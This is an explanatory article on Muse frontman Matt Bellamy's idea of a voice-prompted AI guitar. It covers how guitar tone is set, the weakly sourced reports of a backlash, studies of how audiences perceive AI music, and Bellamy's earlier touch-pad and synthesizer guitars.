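# Matt Bellamy's proposal for a voice-controlled AI guitar, and the criticism of it

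## What Bellamy proposed, and how an electric guitar gets its sound

Matt Bellamy is the singer, guitarist and main songwriter of Muse, a rock band he formed in 1994 with two schoolmates from Teignmouth, in Devon, England. Muse have long sung about technology, often with dread. SF Encyclopedia's *Muse* mentions the "techno-fears" of their 2001 song "New Born". Their tenth album, *The Wow! Signal*, came out in June 2026. They toured North America in July and August and then, according to their label, Warner Music Ireland, played 16 arena dates in Britain and the rest of Europe.

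In November 2026, while that tour was still running, Bellamy told the website Guitar.com that he would like to bring artificial intelligence into the guitar. The celebrity-news site RadarOnline reported outrage at the idea in *Muse Frontman Matt Bellamy Under Fire Over AI Guitar Plan* (Tinney, 2026). The article quotes Bellamy as liking "the idea of trying to integrate AI components into guitars", so that a player can "prompt a guitar to sound a certain way". A prompt is an instruction to an AI system in ordinary words, typed or spoken. Bellamy had speech in mind, saying that you could "talk to your guitar and tell it how you want it to sound", according to Real Rock 105.7's *Muse's Matt Bellamy Has His Sights Set On An AI-Powered Guitar* (2026).

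Tinney's quotation ends with Bellamy saying "I'd like to explore that". An ellipsis comes just before those words, so something may have been cut, but "that" most naturally refers to prompting a guitar. As reported, this is a wish, although Tinney's headline calls it a "plan". Bellamy does not appear to have announced a prototype, a partner or a release date. Manson Guitar Works, the Devon guitar maker in which he holds a majority share, did launch an instrument that same month. Horsley (2026), in *Matt Bellamy played in a ’60s covers band with Graham Coxon*, described it as a limited edition for Coxon, the guitarist of Blur. Its selling points are features guitarists have had for decades, namely humbuckers (pickups that cancel electrical hum), a Sustainiac (a circuit that keeps a string ringing) and, on one version, a switch that cuts the sound.

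Still, Bellamy's ideas sometimes become products. In 2022 he told Guitar World that he was working with a few people on a feature based on the sound of the song "Supermassive Black Hole", which uses fuzz, an extreme kind of distortion. He hoped to release it later that year. ABC Audio (2025) reported the launch of a Manson fuzz pedal, co-designed by Bellamy and named after the song. If the pedal grew out of the 2022 idea, developing it took about three years and didn't require AI.

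Real Rock 105.7 reported that Bellamy compared the talking guitar to AI synthesizers that can produce a tone in seconds. That speed is appealing because finding a sound by hand can take an afternoon. But the comparison only partly holds. A synthesizer makes its sound entirely with electronics or software, so a description in words could in principle determine all of it, while a guitar's sound starts with a player's fingers on a string, which a prompt can't control.

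Bellamy did not offer the idea as a replacement for players. In the same interview he predicted that live music would be "trending upwards, with real musicians playing", because "it's the only thing we know is real". He had made a similar case in June 2026 to the British newspaper The Sun, whose interview Viply's *Matt Bellamy* (2026) reported in German. He thought young listeners were drifting from pop, hip-hop and dance music towards something rawer and messier, because AI now ran through everything they did, from homework to art, and they were drawn to what they knew was real. His evidence was thin, mostly two boys in his own family, aged 22 and 14, and he admitted he could be wrong. In October he had also explained to Guitar World why mistakes are an important part of his playing (Astley-Brown, 2026, *That pedal sounded amazing*).

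Bellamy's attitude to technology has warmed over the years. He told Premier Guitar that earlier Muse albums such as *Drones* had been "more resistant to the idea of technology", both in their lyrics and in how the band worked in the studio, whereas *Simulation Theory*, their eighth, was about "what it means to embrace technology and be positive about it". His interest in an AI guitar follows this earlier change. Whether it is compatible with the value he places on human performance depends on which part of a guitar's sound the AI would take over.

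### From the string to the loudspeaker

Guitarists use "tone" to mean the character of a sound, as distinct from the notes. The same A on the same string can sound clear or heavily distorted, depending on the signal chain, which is the path from the string through the pickup, effects, amplifier and loudspeaker. Each stage changes the sound.

The open fifth string, an A, vibrates 110 times a second and, more weakly, at multiples of that rate called harmonics: 220, 330, 440 and so on. The relative strengths of the harmonics account for much of what a listener hears as tone. A player shapes that tone by hand before any electricity is involved. Picking close to the bridge, where the strings are anchored, brings out the high harmonics and gives a thinner, more cutting sound.

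The pickup sits beneath the strings and consists of a set of magnets inside a coil of very fine wire. When a steel string moves, it disturbs the magnetic field and creates a small alternating voltage in the coil that follows the string's motion. The pickup's type and position both affect the sound. In *I wanted a guitar that would lead me down a path*, an earlier Guitar.com interview from 2020, Bellamy said that a trio needs a chunky guitar sound and that Fender guitars often sounded too thin for that. He had wanted an instrument somewhere between a Fender Telecaster and a Gibson SG in sound, shape and feel.

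The signal usually goes from the guitar to one or more effects, which are devices or programs that alter it. Delay adds echoes, reverb imitates the sound of a room, and distortion roughens the note by squashing the peaks of the signal. Each effect has parameters, which are values the player sets with knobs or on a screen. The main parameter of a delay is the time between echoes. At 120 beats a minute, a delay time of half a second puts an echo on the next beat, and a slightly different value makes the part sound out of time.

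Changing one parameter of a distortion effect, the gain, can take a guitar's sound from clean to fuzz without any change in the playing. A common textbook model is output = tanh(g × input), where g is the gain and tanh is a curve that runs almost straight for small values and then levels off at 1. If the input is a pure 110-hertz wave of height 1, the output at low gain is mostly the same wave, with a height of about g, plus a new component at 330 hertz with a height of about g³/12. Doubling the gain therefore doubles the height of the original wave but multiplies the height of the new harmonic by eight. At very high gain the output approaches a square wave, in which the 330-hertz component is a third as strong as the 110-hertz component and another, at 550 hertz, is a fifth as strong.

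The amplifier then makes the signal strong enough to drive a loudspeaker. Guitar amplifiers, unlike hi-fi ones, are meant to change the sound, and players choose them for how they change it. A typical guitar speaker reproduces little above about 5,000 hertz, so it filters the high-frequency fizz out of a distorted note. Players who want the fizz can skip both the amplifier and the speaker and send the signal straight to the venue's sound system, a method known as DI, for direct injection.

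Many players now replace the amplifier with amp modelling, software that imitates the sound of a particular amplifier. The software represents knob settings as numbers, so a player can save them all as a preset and recall them at once, usually with a foot switch. Presets matter for Bellamy's idea because a machine that can change those numbers can change nearly everything a guitarist would otherwise adjust by hand.

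Digital equipment adds latency, the delay between playing a note and hearing it. Software handles sound in small batches. A batch of 128 samples, at 48,000 samples a second, takes just under three milliseconds to fill, and the delays from several devices in a chain add up. Sound already takes about nine milliseconds to reach a guitarist standing three metres from a loudspeaker. A few milliseconds more do little harm, but a tenth of a second makes playing in time very hard.

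An AI system can take time to act on a prompt without interrupting the guitarist. If it takes four seconds to work out new settings, the guitarist can keep playing with the old ones meanwhile. Only a system that had to process every note as it was played would need to work in real time.

### One tone, set by hand

Bellamy's stage equipment, described in *I wanted a guitar that would lead me down a path*, is an example of what this work involves now. He used Kempers, digital units that store measured imitations of real amplifiers, and he had made the imitations himself in the studio. The main ones were of a 1964 Vox AC30, a Marshall JTM45 and a Diezel, a modern amplifier with much heavier distortion. Many of his sounds blended the three. For a Marshall tone, he ran two Kempers in stereo, one imitating the Marshall and the other a Vox.

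That was the sound sent to the audience's loudspeakers. On stage, Bellamy also had a real Diezel amplifier with four channels: the first set completely clean, the second close to a Vox, the third closer to a Marshall and the fourth for high-gain metal. It played loudly through a cabinet behind him, and his vocal microphone picked it up. He wanted this because, he said, without a loud guitar cabinet on stage the microphone fills up with the sound of cymbals and the mix sounds terrible.

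Another guitarist who wants the Marshall-and-Vox tone has to choose two amplifier models, set the gain, bass, middle, treble and volume on each, balance the pair, and then adjust a channel of the real amplifier to match them. With five controls on each of the three amplifiers, that is fifteen parameters for one tone, before any effects. Many of the controls interact. For example, more gain brings up harmonics that the player then has to reduce with the treble control. The player adjusts one control, plays a chord, listens, and adjusts another until the tone sounds right, then saves the preset and starts on the next song.

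Bellamy estimated that he used as many as ten amplifier sounds in a show. He said a distorted guitar loses its impact after five or ten minutes because listeners get used to the range of frequencies it occupies, until "it's just white noise". So by the sixth song he wanted a completely different tone from the first. He conceded that the real amplifiers sounded better than the Kempers, but he used the Kempers because they made it practical to change sounds several times within a song.

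This largely explains why Bellamy would want to ask for a tone out loud. He had been saying for years that the guitar's future lay in its sounds. In MusicRadar's *Muse's Matt Bellamy* (2018), he said that "the guitar has become a textural instrument rather than a lead instrument". In Guitar World's *Matt Bellamy on running Manson Guitars, buying Jeff Buckley's Telecaster* (2020), he thought the guitar would stay relevant as long as it could "keep up with making interesting sounds". He told Guitar.com that year that finding new sounds was getting harder, and that he might try starting from a sound and writing the riff afterwards. A tool that produces an unfamiliar tone in seconds would suit that way of writing well.

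Even a single pedal can be awkward to set by hand. Curwen (2026), reviewing the Manson fuzz pedal for Guitarist magazine in *Fuzz Revelation*, praised its range of tones but found it hard to see the settings at a glance because the engraved knobs have no clear line on them. Voice control would avoid that problem, but it would not improve the feel of the instrument in the hands, which was the quality Bellamy valued most in 2020. He said that effects could take a player anywhere, but that his own design made him play differently, and come up with different ideas, than a Stratocaster or a Gibson did.

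### Settings, a new effect, or the music itself

In that 2020 interview, Bellamy also said that a guitarist in a three-piece band needs a sound that is "thick in tone and broad, and not plinky and thin". That description would work as a prompt, but it is less clear what a machine should do with it, because the machine might decide any of three different things.

The system might choose amplifier and effect settings from a description in words, which can be called text-to-tone. For example, it could pick the Marshall amplifier model over the Vox, raise the gain and middle, and lower the treble. A patient player with the same equipment could get the same sound by hand, and can still adjust any setting afterwards if the system's choice is wrong.

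An AI system that writes code could instead create a new effect when the player wants a sound that their existing equipment can't produce. For instance, it could thicken a note by adding a quiet copy an octave lower that swells only as the note dies away. The guitarist would still play every note, but might have no idea how the effect works.

Alternatively, the machine might decide the music itself, composing the part or producing a finished recording, which is called generative music. A guitar of this kind already exists. TemPolor's Melo-D turns text prompts into parts for the owner to learn and play, according to Guitar World's *The world’s first generative AI guitar creates playable parts from user prompts* (2026). Its buyers are beginners who ask it for something to play.

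The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. A pitch-shifting effect can add a harmony that the guitarist didn't play, and Bellamy is fond of pitch-shifting. In 2020 he was discussing a guitar with the components of a Whammy, a well-known pitch-shifting pedal, built into the body. A rough test is whether the music can continue after the player stops. Generated music can, while a sound altered only by new settings or a new effect dies away, perhaps after some echoes.

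Bellamy's quoted words are about tone. He talked of a guitar that would "sound a certain way" and of telling it "how you want it to sound", and neither phrase implies that a machine would choose the notes. The plainest reading is that the AI would adjust settings. He could also have meant a new effect, and the comparison with synthesizers slightly supports that reading, since people buy synthesizers partly to get sounds they have never heard before. He also spoke of putting the AI into the guitar, which is an odd place for it if its job is to adjust settings, because most of the fifteen parameters in the Marshall-and-Vox tone belong to equipment further down the chain. The guitar would have to carry its own effects and amp modelling, or send instructions to that equipment.

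## The criticism and the evidence of a backlash

RadarOnline published Tinney's article as an "exclusive" on 22 November 2026. Tinney writes that Bellamy "has sparked fresh outrage", and a later heading uses the word "fury". The criticism comes from one person, whom Tinney calls "a music industry source" and later "the insider". Tinney doesn't give this person's name, job or any connection to Muse. The social media headline cites "Insiders", in the plural.

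Only two of the source's remarks describe something that had already happened: that "there's been a huge backlash to Matt's comments in online forums", and that Bellamy is "now quite rightly under fire". Tinney names no forum and quotes no post alongside the backlash claim. Most of the other remarks are predictions about how people might react, and they may well be right. Tinney writes that guitarists "would be horrified" by AI in their instrument, that fans would have questions if Bellamy came to rely on it, and that the idea "won't sit comfortably with everyone".

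The next day Real Rock 105.7 ran a report by Will Mendelson on the same Guitar.com interview. Mendelson mentions no backlash and quotes no critic. The station's owner, iHeart, also carried the report on its main site, but Bellamy's remarks seem to have had little other coverage. As of early December 2026, no named guitarist appears to have publicly criticised them, and no forum thread about them has been found. Such threads may still exist, since search engines can take months to index a forum.

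Someone has very likely complained, since views like the source's were circulating well before Bellamy spoke. In May 2026, members of the forum at KVR Audio, a music-software website, were arguing in a thread called *AI disqualifies anyone as a musician! It's like playback*. Some Muse fans probably share those views. But the thread predates Bellamy's November remarks, so it isn't evidence that they caused outrage.

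A dispute over Fender, also in 2026, left much better evidence. Bud Cole, the guitar maker's chief executive, had discussed AI and cover music in an interview with the technology magazine T3. Owen, the news editor of GuitarWorld.com, reported that guitarists objected to Cole's wording. Horsley's report on Cole's later clarification included a YouTube video titled "Cover music is NOT analog AI...wtf", so readers can see who made it and judge whether it is fair to Cole. Even so, AI may not explain all the irritation, because Fender was already unpopular for its legal campaign to protect the shape of the Stratocaster.

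RadarOnline's record is a further reason for caution. Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gives it a low mark for factual reporting. The raters found little political slant, but they criticise RadarOnline for poor sourcing, sensationalism and numerous failed fact checks, including a false story that the singer Ozzy Osbourne was on his deathbed at the start of 2020. They also criticise its habit of attributing stories to an "insider". In 2017 RadarOnline apologised over a story about Sarah Ferguson, the former wife of Prince Andrew, and Princess Diana, according to iMediaEthics' *Sarah Ferguson Selling Info on Princess Diana?* (2017). The site was sold in 2021, but the sale put Dylan Howard back in control, and he had overseen it at various times between 2010 and 2020.

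This history doesn't prove that Tinney's source is invented or wrong. The article's account of what Bellamy said agrees in substance with Mendelson's report. But the only evidence for a "huge backlash" is the source's word, which isn't enough to establish it. The source's objections to the idea could still be good, regardless of who makes them or how few people share them.

### Playing the guitar and setting the equipment

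The source mainly complains that the technology "could take musicianship out of the equation". It starts from the premise that fans admire Bellamy for what he "can physically do with a guitar", and assumes that a guitar that obeys spoken instructions would do an important part of his work for him. It concludes that the idea risks reducing artistry to "little more than pushing buttons".

But the physical feats that fans admire are fretting, picking, bending strings and keeping time, and Bellamy proposed that a machine set the tone, not that it do any of these. The argument moves from playing technique to setting up equipment, so it works only if the two are the same skill. The source conflates them again when it says that people "spend decades developing their technique and discovering their own sound", and that someone might get similar results by talking to a guitar. A prompt might supply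 a distorted sound like Bellamy's, but not the ability to play a fast riff cleanly with it.

Guitarists already do what could fairly be called "pushing buttons" when they recall a preset with their feet. Bellamy has also long been able to ask another person for a sound. On the *Simulation Theory* tour, he wanted to play a particular software synthesizer while moving freely around the stage. His guitar technician, Chris Whitemyer, had to find a way to do it without a computer, according to MusicRadar's *Matt Bellamy has an Arturia Prophet V synth built into his guitar* (2019). Few people would think less of Bellamy's musicianship because Whitemyer helped him. Asking a machine for a tone is similar delegation, although a technician who has worked with a player for years knows things about them that a machine may not.

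A better version of the objection starts from another of the source's remarks, that the point of playing is "the connection between your hands, the instrument, and the sound". Technique and equipment affect each other. Picking twice as hard distorts a note in much the same way as doubling the gain, so the added harmonics grow faster than the original note. The player can turn a nearly clean note into a rough one just by picking harder, and how hard they have to pick depends on the gain. An experienced guitarist sets the gain to suit their picking, then adjusts how they pick to suit that setting.

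Someone who always left the gain to a machine might never learn how it works with their picking. That is a reasonable worry about beginners, but a weaker one about a player like Bellamy, who would hear at once that a setting didn't suit his hands and could change it. The amplifier also responds to picking in the same way whoever chose the setting. The player may lose some understanding of the equipment, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than losing musicianship.

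People who make music for a living seem to make a similar distinction. Inglis (2026), in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, reported a survey of almost 1,200 music creators. More than 70 per cent were working professionals with over a decade's experience in production and engineering. Almost three-fifths saw potential for AI to speed up or automate tedious jobs such as vocal tuning and drum editing, and respondents were most willing to use it for work they considered technical. They counted instrumental ability and critical listening among the essential skills, but a significant number thought that basic mixing skills, such as balancing levels and correcting frequencies, were becoming optional. The survey's sponsor, the audio company Sonarworks, sells an AI voice product and so had an interest in the results, and the respondents were mostly producers and engineers. Still, the results did little to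 promote AI, since only a fifth of respondents felt positive about it.

Bellamy's defenders could also point to earlier calls to ban new instruments. Members of Britain's Musicians' Union wanted to ban synthesizers and drum machines in 1982, according to TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026). In the 1960s, some people called for a ban on the Mellotron, a keyboard that plays tape recordings of other instruments, because they feared it would replace session string players. People worried too much about those machines, but that doesn't show they are worrying too much about this one. The comparison is still useful because a drum machine takes over a drummer's playing and a Mellotron can take over a violinist's, while a guitar that only changes its tone on request takes over much less.

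### A sound of one's own

Setting equipment could be part of the art even if it isn't playing. The source argues that guitar playing depends on "individuality, experimentation, and years of dedication". On this view, a player's sound is valuable because it is individual, and it becomes individual through years of trial and error. A machine that supplied a comparable sound on request would make those years unnecessary and so remove "the very qualities that make great guitarists special".

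Bellamy has given this argument some of its best support. Around the release of *Simulation Theory*, he said in Guitar World's *Muse Main Man Matt Bellamy Talks New Album, the Cinematic 'Simulation Theory'* that he was trying to create "my own sound and my own take on the instrument". He was also calling the guitar a textural instrument rather than a lead one. If the guitar mainly adds texture to a song, then choosing that texture is a musical decision, like choosing a chord, and the search for a tone is more than preparation.

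The search also has practical benefits. A player who spends an afternoon turning knobs hears many sounds they weren't looking for, and one of them may be the start of a song. A player who writes a prompt asks for a sound they can already describe, so the result could still surprise them, but such accidents would happen less often. Turning the knobs also teaches the player what each control does, which helps when a familiar setting sounds wrong on a stage or in a room.

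Korff (2026), in *Positive Grid Reactor*, tested much of this in practice. The Reactor is a guitar amplifier, already on sale, that can choose its own settings from a prompt. Korff cited the author Joanna Maciejewska, who wants AI to do the laundry and dishes so that people can do art and writing, and asked whether shaping a guitar's tone is art or a chore. Korff's answer depended on the equipment: assembling a board of physical pedals, or picking the right amplifier for a recording, is creative, but scrolling through a menu of imitation effects often feels like a chore and can be left to a machine.

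That distinction is sensible, but it is also a matter of taste. Some players enjoy menus, and others would rather not use pedals at all. The distinction may also understate how much menu choices affect the sound. Choosing a fuzz over a milder distortion changes the sound by the same amount whether the guitarist uses a pedal or a screen. If the choice is artistic when made with a pedal, it is hard to see why the tedium of a menu would stop it from being artistic.

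Korff's tests also lend some support to the worry about individuality. The amplifier did best when asked for well-known sounds. Its results for famous songs were "easily 'professional cover band' quality", and Korff got them far faster than by hand. When given a deliberately absurd request for six copies of one distortion pedal in a row, it offered four heavily distorted approximations, because the equipment has room for only one such effect. If guitarists take whatever such a system offers first, many of them could end up with the same few famous tones. More than a third of the creators in Inglis's survey feared that relying on AI would compromise their creative intent or the individuality of their work, and respondents often described AI output as generic or bland.

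However, guitarists copied famous tones long before AI. They bought the same pedals as their heroes and, later, downloaded other people's presets. The Reactor comes with access to a large library of sounds made by other owners. A prompt makes copying quicker, but a player who wants a different sound can also use it as a starting point.

The claim that the machine would make the years of work unnecessary also has a gap. When Korff asked for the opening guitar sound of the Red Hot Chili Peppers' "Under the Bridge", the amplifier added more chorus, a shimmering effect, than the original has, and the low notes lacked grit. Korff asked for less chorus and more grit, and the second attempt was right. Making that correction took a trained ear and a clear memory of the record. A beginner might have accepted the first version. Prompting makes it less necessary to know which control produces which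 change, but guitarists still need to know what to listen for.

The argument about individuality is therefore stronger than the one about musicianship, but it is an objection to the habit of accepting the machine's first suggestion every time, not to the instrument itself. It hardly applies to a player who knows the sound they want, rejects three attempts and then adjusts the fourth. Bellamy's record of building tones from blended amplifiers suggests he would use the guitar this way, though not every buyer would.

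### What audiences pay for

The source also objects on behalf of the audience, saying that people pay to watch musicians, "not to hear something that could have been generated by a machine". This argument holds only if audiences value human performance and a guitar tone set by AI spoils that value. Researchers have studied the first claim a fair amount, but the second is harder to support.

In *AI Performer Bias* (2025), Giombini, Ansani and colleagues showed 120 people videos of three classical piano pieces. Each piece had two versions with the same audio. One showed a professional pianist pretending to play, and the other showed the piano playing by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. Participants rated the pianist's versions as more likeable, more engaging, more emotionally positive and higher in quality. Their musical expertise did not affect this preference, but their attitudes to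 AI did. When asked how the versions differed, they described nonexistent differences in rhythm, dynamics and even dissonance.

Because the audio was the same, the preference must have come from what people saw and believed. This supports the premise that audiences value a human performer. It also shows that this value may have little to do with the sound, since the participants preferred a pianist who was not playing.

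Beliefs don't always have this effect. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, with 400 native English speakers in Britain and the United States. Each participant heard three songs with Norwegian lyrics, so that the words would not influence the ratings. Half read that human musicians had made the songs, and half that AI models had. Before each song, they also read a short description of its maker's good, bad or neutral conduct. They then rated the song on 100-point scales.

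The researchers had predicted higher ratings for the supposedly human songs, but they found no significant difference on any of their eight measures, which included liking, beauty, creativity and feeling moved. A description of the maker's bad behaviour had a larger effect. When the maker was a human musician, it lowered liking by about 8.4 points compared with a neutral description.

This is weaker evidence of indifference to AI than it first appears. With neutral descriptions, liking scores were about 4.1 points lower under the AI label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.1 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The estimates for beauty, creativity and feeling moved were also lower. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so it could have missed a small penalty for AI but was unlikely to miss a large one.

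Other experiments are similarly mixed. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared three groups of listeners. Average liking scores were 2.87 for music with an AI label, 2.89 for music with no label and 3.15 for music presented as a soundtrack. The soundtrack label raised the score, but the AI label did not measurably lower it compared with no label. The average emotional intensity that listeners reported did not differ significantly between the groups.

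In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) examined whether people imagine stories while they listen. Their two studies had 399 American participants in total, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. In the second study, listeners who believed that an AI had composed a piece imagined fewer stories and became less absorbed in them, regardless of who had composed it. That may matter to Muse, whose albums often have a story or theme.

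*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and found the same unevenness. Listeners' belief that AI had made the music affected considered judgements, such as those of quality and authenticity, more consistently than it affected immediate emotional responses. In one set of experiments, an AI label hurt responses to classical music more than responses to electronic music. The review covers little music close to rock. In one study, 32 progressive-metal fans generally preferred human compositions, though a few selected AI excerpts came close on some measures. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels, and the AI label did not generally hurt their responses.

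These results apply only partly to Bellamy's guitar. The paper by He and Sun distinguishes music that AI generates or performs from music in which a person uses AI as a tool and keeps control of the artistic process. A guitar that sets its own tone on request is a tool in this sense. None of the paper's 18 studies had listeners judge a human guitarist whose tone AI had set. The audience at a Muse concert would see Bellamy playing, as participants in the piano experiment saw a pianist, but Bellamy would really be playing. If anything, that experiment suggests that the audience would be content.

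The label "AI guitar" could still cause trouble, because people may assume that the machine writes or plays the music, particularly since guitars that generate parts, such as the Melo-D, are already on sale. Listeners with that mistaken belief might show the same reluctance as those who believe that a whole song is AI-made. Researchers could test this quite easily by playing everyone the same recording of one guitarist and telling some listeners that the guitarist had set the tone by hand, others that AI had set it, and a third group nothing. If the AI group liked the recording less than the other two groups did, that would suggest audiences care more about how the tone was set than the existing experiments suggest.

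The source's remark also raises a question of honesty. When Guitar World readers debated faked guitar playing, one argued that people pay to see a player "with the premise of you being honest". A guitarist who mimes to a recording deceives the audience, who believe they are watching someone play. But few people in an arena have any belief about who set the treble control. If Bellamy told them a machine had done it, the remaining objection would be about taste rather than deception.

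### The charge of contradiction

According to the source, it is "ironic" that Bellamy thinks audiences crave authentic music while he explores AI-powered guitars. This is a contradiction only if one reads his praise of authenticity as a rejection of AI in music generally. But his prediction was about "real musicians playing", and a musician who plays through a tone chosen by AI is still a real musician playing, so Bellamy can consistently want both. He was also predicting what listeners will want, which doesn't commit him to any particular equipment.

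A more serious difficulty is that an AI guitar could undermine Bellamy's own reason for thinking live performance will matter, which is that "it's the only thing we know is real". Listeners are poor at detecting AI by ear. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 melodies to 71 people with musical training and asked them to judge whether each was by a human, an AI or the two together. The link between their answers and the truth was statistically significant but very small. The study used short melodies, and a concert audience can also see the performer. But if a guitar can contain an AI, the audience can't be sure from watching the guitarist how much the guitar is doing. According to the source, fans might question "what they're actually hearing".

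According to Viply, Bellamy suggested in June that AI was driving young listeners towards rawer music. This adds to the tension because, if he is right, part of a rock band's appeal is the absence of AI, and even a small, harmless use of it would reduce that appeal.

It is doubtful, though, that the electric guitar is still free of AI. Horsley notes that AI often underlies digital amp modelling, and many guitarists now play through amp models without anyone accusing them of handing over their music. Listeners who want no AI anywhere in the sound would have to reject many of those performances too, but those who want a person to be playing have no reason to. Listeners in the second group would benefit from knowing what the AI does, and a band can tell them. Musicians seem willing to disclose their use of AI. In Inglis's survey, a large majority favoured either full openness about it or admitting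 to it when asked, and only 6 per cent preferred to conceal it.

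## The technology Muse already uses on stage

Before Muse had a record deal, Bellamy told the guitar maker Hugh Manson that if the band got one, the first thing he would order was a custom guitar. He kept his word, according to Adrian Ashton, now chief executive of Manson Guitar Works, in a July 2025 interview with the retailer guitarguitar. The guitar became known as the DeLorean because of its aluminium finish. MusicRadar's *In praise of* lists two effects built into its body, a deliberately erratic fuzz called the Fuzz Factory and the Phase 90, which adds a slow sweeping motion to the sound. Guitarists normally use both as floor pedals. The guitar dates from around 2000, so built-in effects would not be new to Bellamy.

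The guitar he followed it with, now on sale again as the Black Edition, has a fuzz, a sustainer and a copper plate near the top of the body that controls a wah, an effect that emphasises a narrow band of frequencies and moves it up and down. The player waves a hand near the plate, which disturbs a weak radio-frequency field around it, and the wah moves with the hand as it would with the foot on a wah pedal. In Manson Guitar Works' *Matt, if you could only have one guitar in the world*, Bellamy recalls finding the effect in a Tokyo pedal shop. He wanted the sustainer to hold a note while the plate gave it movement, a little like a theremin, an electronic instrument that players control without touching it.

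Bellamy still works this way. The headline of Astley-Brown's October 2026 interview quotes him saying "I need this on the guitar" about another pedal, which he used in a show the same night. In both cases he heard a particular sound and then wanted it in the instrument. With an AI guitar, he would install the AI first and find the sounds later.

Bellamy does not adjust all of the built-in effects himself. Premier Guitar's *Rig Rundown*, filmed on the current tour, shows a mirrored Manson guitar whose Phase 90 has no outside controls. His technician, Whitemyer, sets it from the back and leaves it at that setting. Whitemyer also labels the controls on Bellamy's main guitar so that Bellamy can concentrate on singing.

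Bellamy sings for much of a show, into a microphone connected to the arena's speakers, so he can't easily ask a voice-controlled guitar for less treble halfway through a verse. He could speak to it in the studio, at soundcheck or between songs, or Whitemyer could do it for him. During a song, a hand control would usually be better.

### A touch pad on a guitar

Bellamy's best-known hand control is a touch pad set into the guitar's body. According to Reverb's *Muse's Greatest Gear Moments*, he first had one fitted around 2006 to operate a Korg Kaoss Pad, an effects unit that responds to a finger sliding over a surface. Premier Guitar reports that the guitar on the current tour holds only the controller, and the Kaoss Pad sits in a rack with the rest of the equipment.

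The guitar's touchpad controls the Kaoss Pad through MIDI, a standard for sending musical instructions as numbers. The touchpad measures the finger's horizontal and vertical position and sends each as a value from 0 to 127. Suppose the Kaoss Pad uses the horizontal value to shift the pitch, from an octave down at 0 to an octave up at 127, and the vertical value to set the volume of the shifted copy. A finger three-quarters of the way across sends 95, which raises the pitch by about six semitones, or half an octave. If the finger slides, the touchpad sends a stream of new values and the pitch glides. Each message takes just under a millisecond to send over a standard MIDI cable.

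The touch pad only changes how the rack processes the guitar's signal, which reaches the rack separately. A voice-controlled guitar could work the same way, with a microphone on the body and the AI in the rack, so the instrument would need very little new hardware.

Bellamy told Guitar World in 2020 that some buyers of the touch-pad guitars hadn't realised they would need to connect them to a Kaoss Pad or synthesizer. He wanted a guitar that did something interesting straight out of the box. Manson had already made him one with a touch pad that controlled the working parts of a Whammy pedal inside, which could move a note up or down by as much as two octaves. He had used it on the 2019 tour for the solo in "Break It To Me". But each one took a month or two to build, which made it too expensive to sell.

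In the same interview, he admitted that he kept trying to fit more electronics into a guitar than the body could hold. He hoped smaller technology would eventually let the guitar work without outside equipment. This may explain why he wants the AI in the guitar itself.

The bass that Chris Wolstenholme of Muse plays for the song "Madness" contains a PC about the size of a pack of cards. His technician turns the PC on three songs beforehand so that Windows has time to start.

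### The synthesizer guitar of 2019

The closest thing to an AI guitar that Bellamy has used is probably the one Whitemyer handed him in Houston in 2019, seven songs into the first night of the *Simulation Theory* tour. It let him play Arturia's Prophet V, a software imitation of a classic synthesizer, without a separate computer or a cable. According to Fast-and-Wide, a professional audio website, Whitemyer approached the Swedish company Mind Music Labs at the NAMM trade show only weeks before the tour. Mind made a small audio board that could run music software, and Fishman made the TriplePlay, a pickup Bellamy already used. The two companies and Arturia got the system working inside a guitar in time for the first show.

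An ordinary pickup produces one signal for all six strings. The TriplePlay senses each string separately, because its job is to work out which notes the player is playing. It measures how many times a second a string vibrates and converts the result into a MIDI note number:

note number = 69 + 12 × log₂(frequency ÷ 440)

The open fifth string vibrates at 110 hertz, a quarter of 440, so its number is 69 − 24 = 45. At the third fret it vibrates at about 131 hertz, so the number is 48, three semitones higher. The system also sends a value for how hard the player picked the string, and more values if the player bends the note.

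Detecting a note's pitch takes time because a simple detector needs at least one full vibration of the string. That takes about three milliseconds for the highest open string and twelve for the lowest, not counting any delay from the synthesizer. Fast-and-Wide reports that Mind's chief technology officer flew to Fishman's headquarters to work on fitting the board into the guitar and making the delay extremely short.

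The note data then went to the Prophet V, running on the board in the guitar's body. The synthesizer generated a new wave at the right pitch and shaped it with a preset. Frédéric Brun, Arturia's chief executive, said that Bellamy used the same software and preset on stage as in the studio. Audiences could therefore hear the synthesizer sound from the recording of "The Dark Side" played live from a guitar.

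Bellamy still chose and played the notes, and decided when each one began and ended. He could bend a string, and his picking could affect the volume or brightness if the preset allowed it. But the string's harmonics never reached the synthesizer, so almost all of the tone came from the preset. Picking closer to the bridge or using a different guitar body would not have thinned the synthesizer sound.

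In that respect, the 2019 guitar departed further from ordinary guitar playing than the one Bellamy now proposes. If an AI turns up the gain on an amplifier model, the audience still hears the player's own string, distorted. The comparison with AI synthesizers only partly fits an ordinary guitar, but it fits the 2019 guitar very well, because a system that could write a good preset from a description would determine nearly the whole tone. Letting a machine choose the settings would be new. In 2019 a person had chosen them, and Bellamy knew what he would hear.

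Bellamy didn't know the guitar was coming, however, because Whitemyer hadn't told him that anyone was trying to build one. Whitemyer received it a week before the first show and tested it by leaving it on for four hours, switching it off and on at least 50 times and bouncing it off a mattress. Bellamy's response was "Oh, Cool". Fast-and-Wide's account relies on Whitemyer and the companies involved, who had reason to praise the result, but Whitemyer said the guitar was on stage every night.

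Turning a string's vibration into data can also make a player's mistakes more noticeable. On an ordinary guitar, a finger that brushes the wrong string may add only a faint scrape. A note detector can register that scrape as a note, which the synthesizer then plays at full length. Bellamy values mistakes, as he told Guitar World in October. Around the time of *Simulation Theory*, he told Premier Guitar that his models on stage were Jimi Hendrix and Kurt Cobain, and that he liked "creating a scenario where mistakes are okay". An AI that corrected his timing or pitch would remove his mistakes, while one that only set the tone would not. Nothing he has said about the AI guitar suggests that he wants his playing corrected.

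### What owning a guitar company changes

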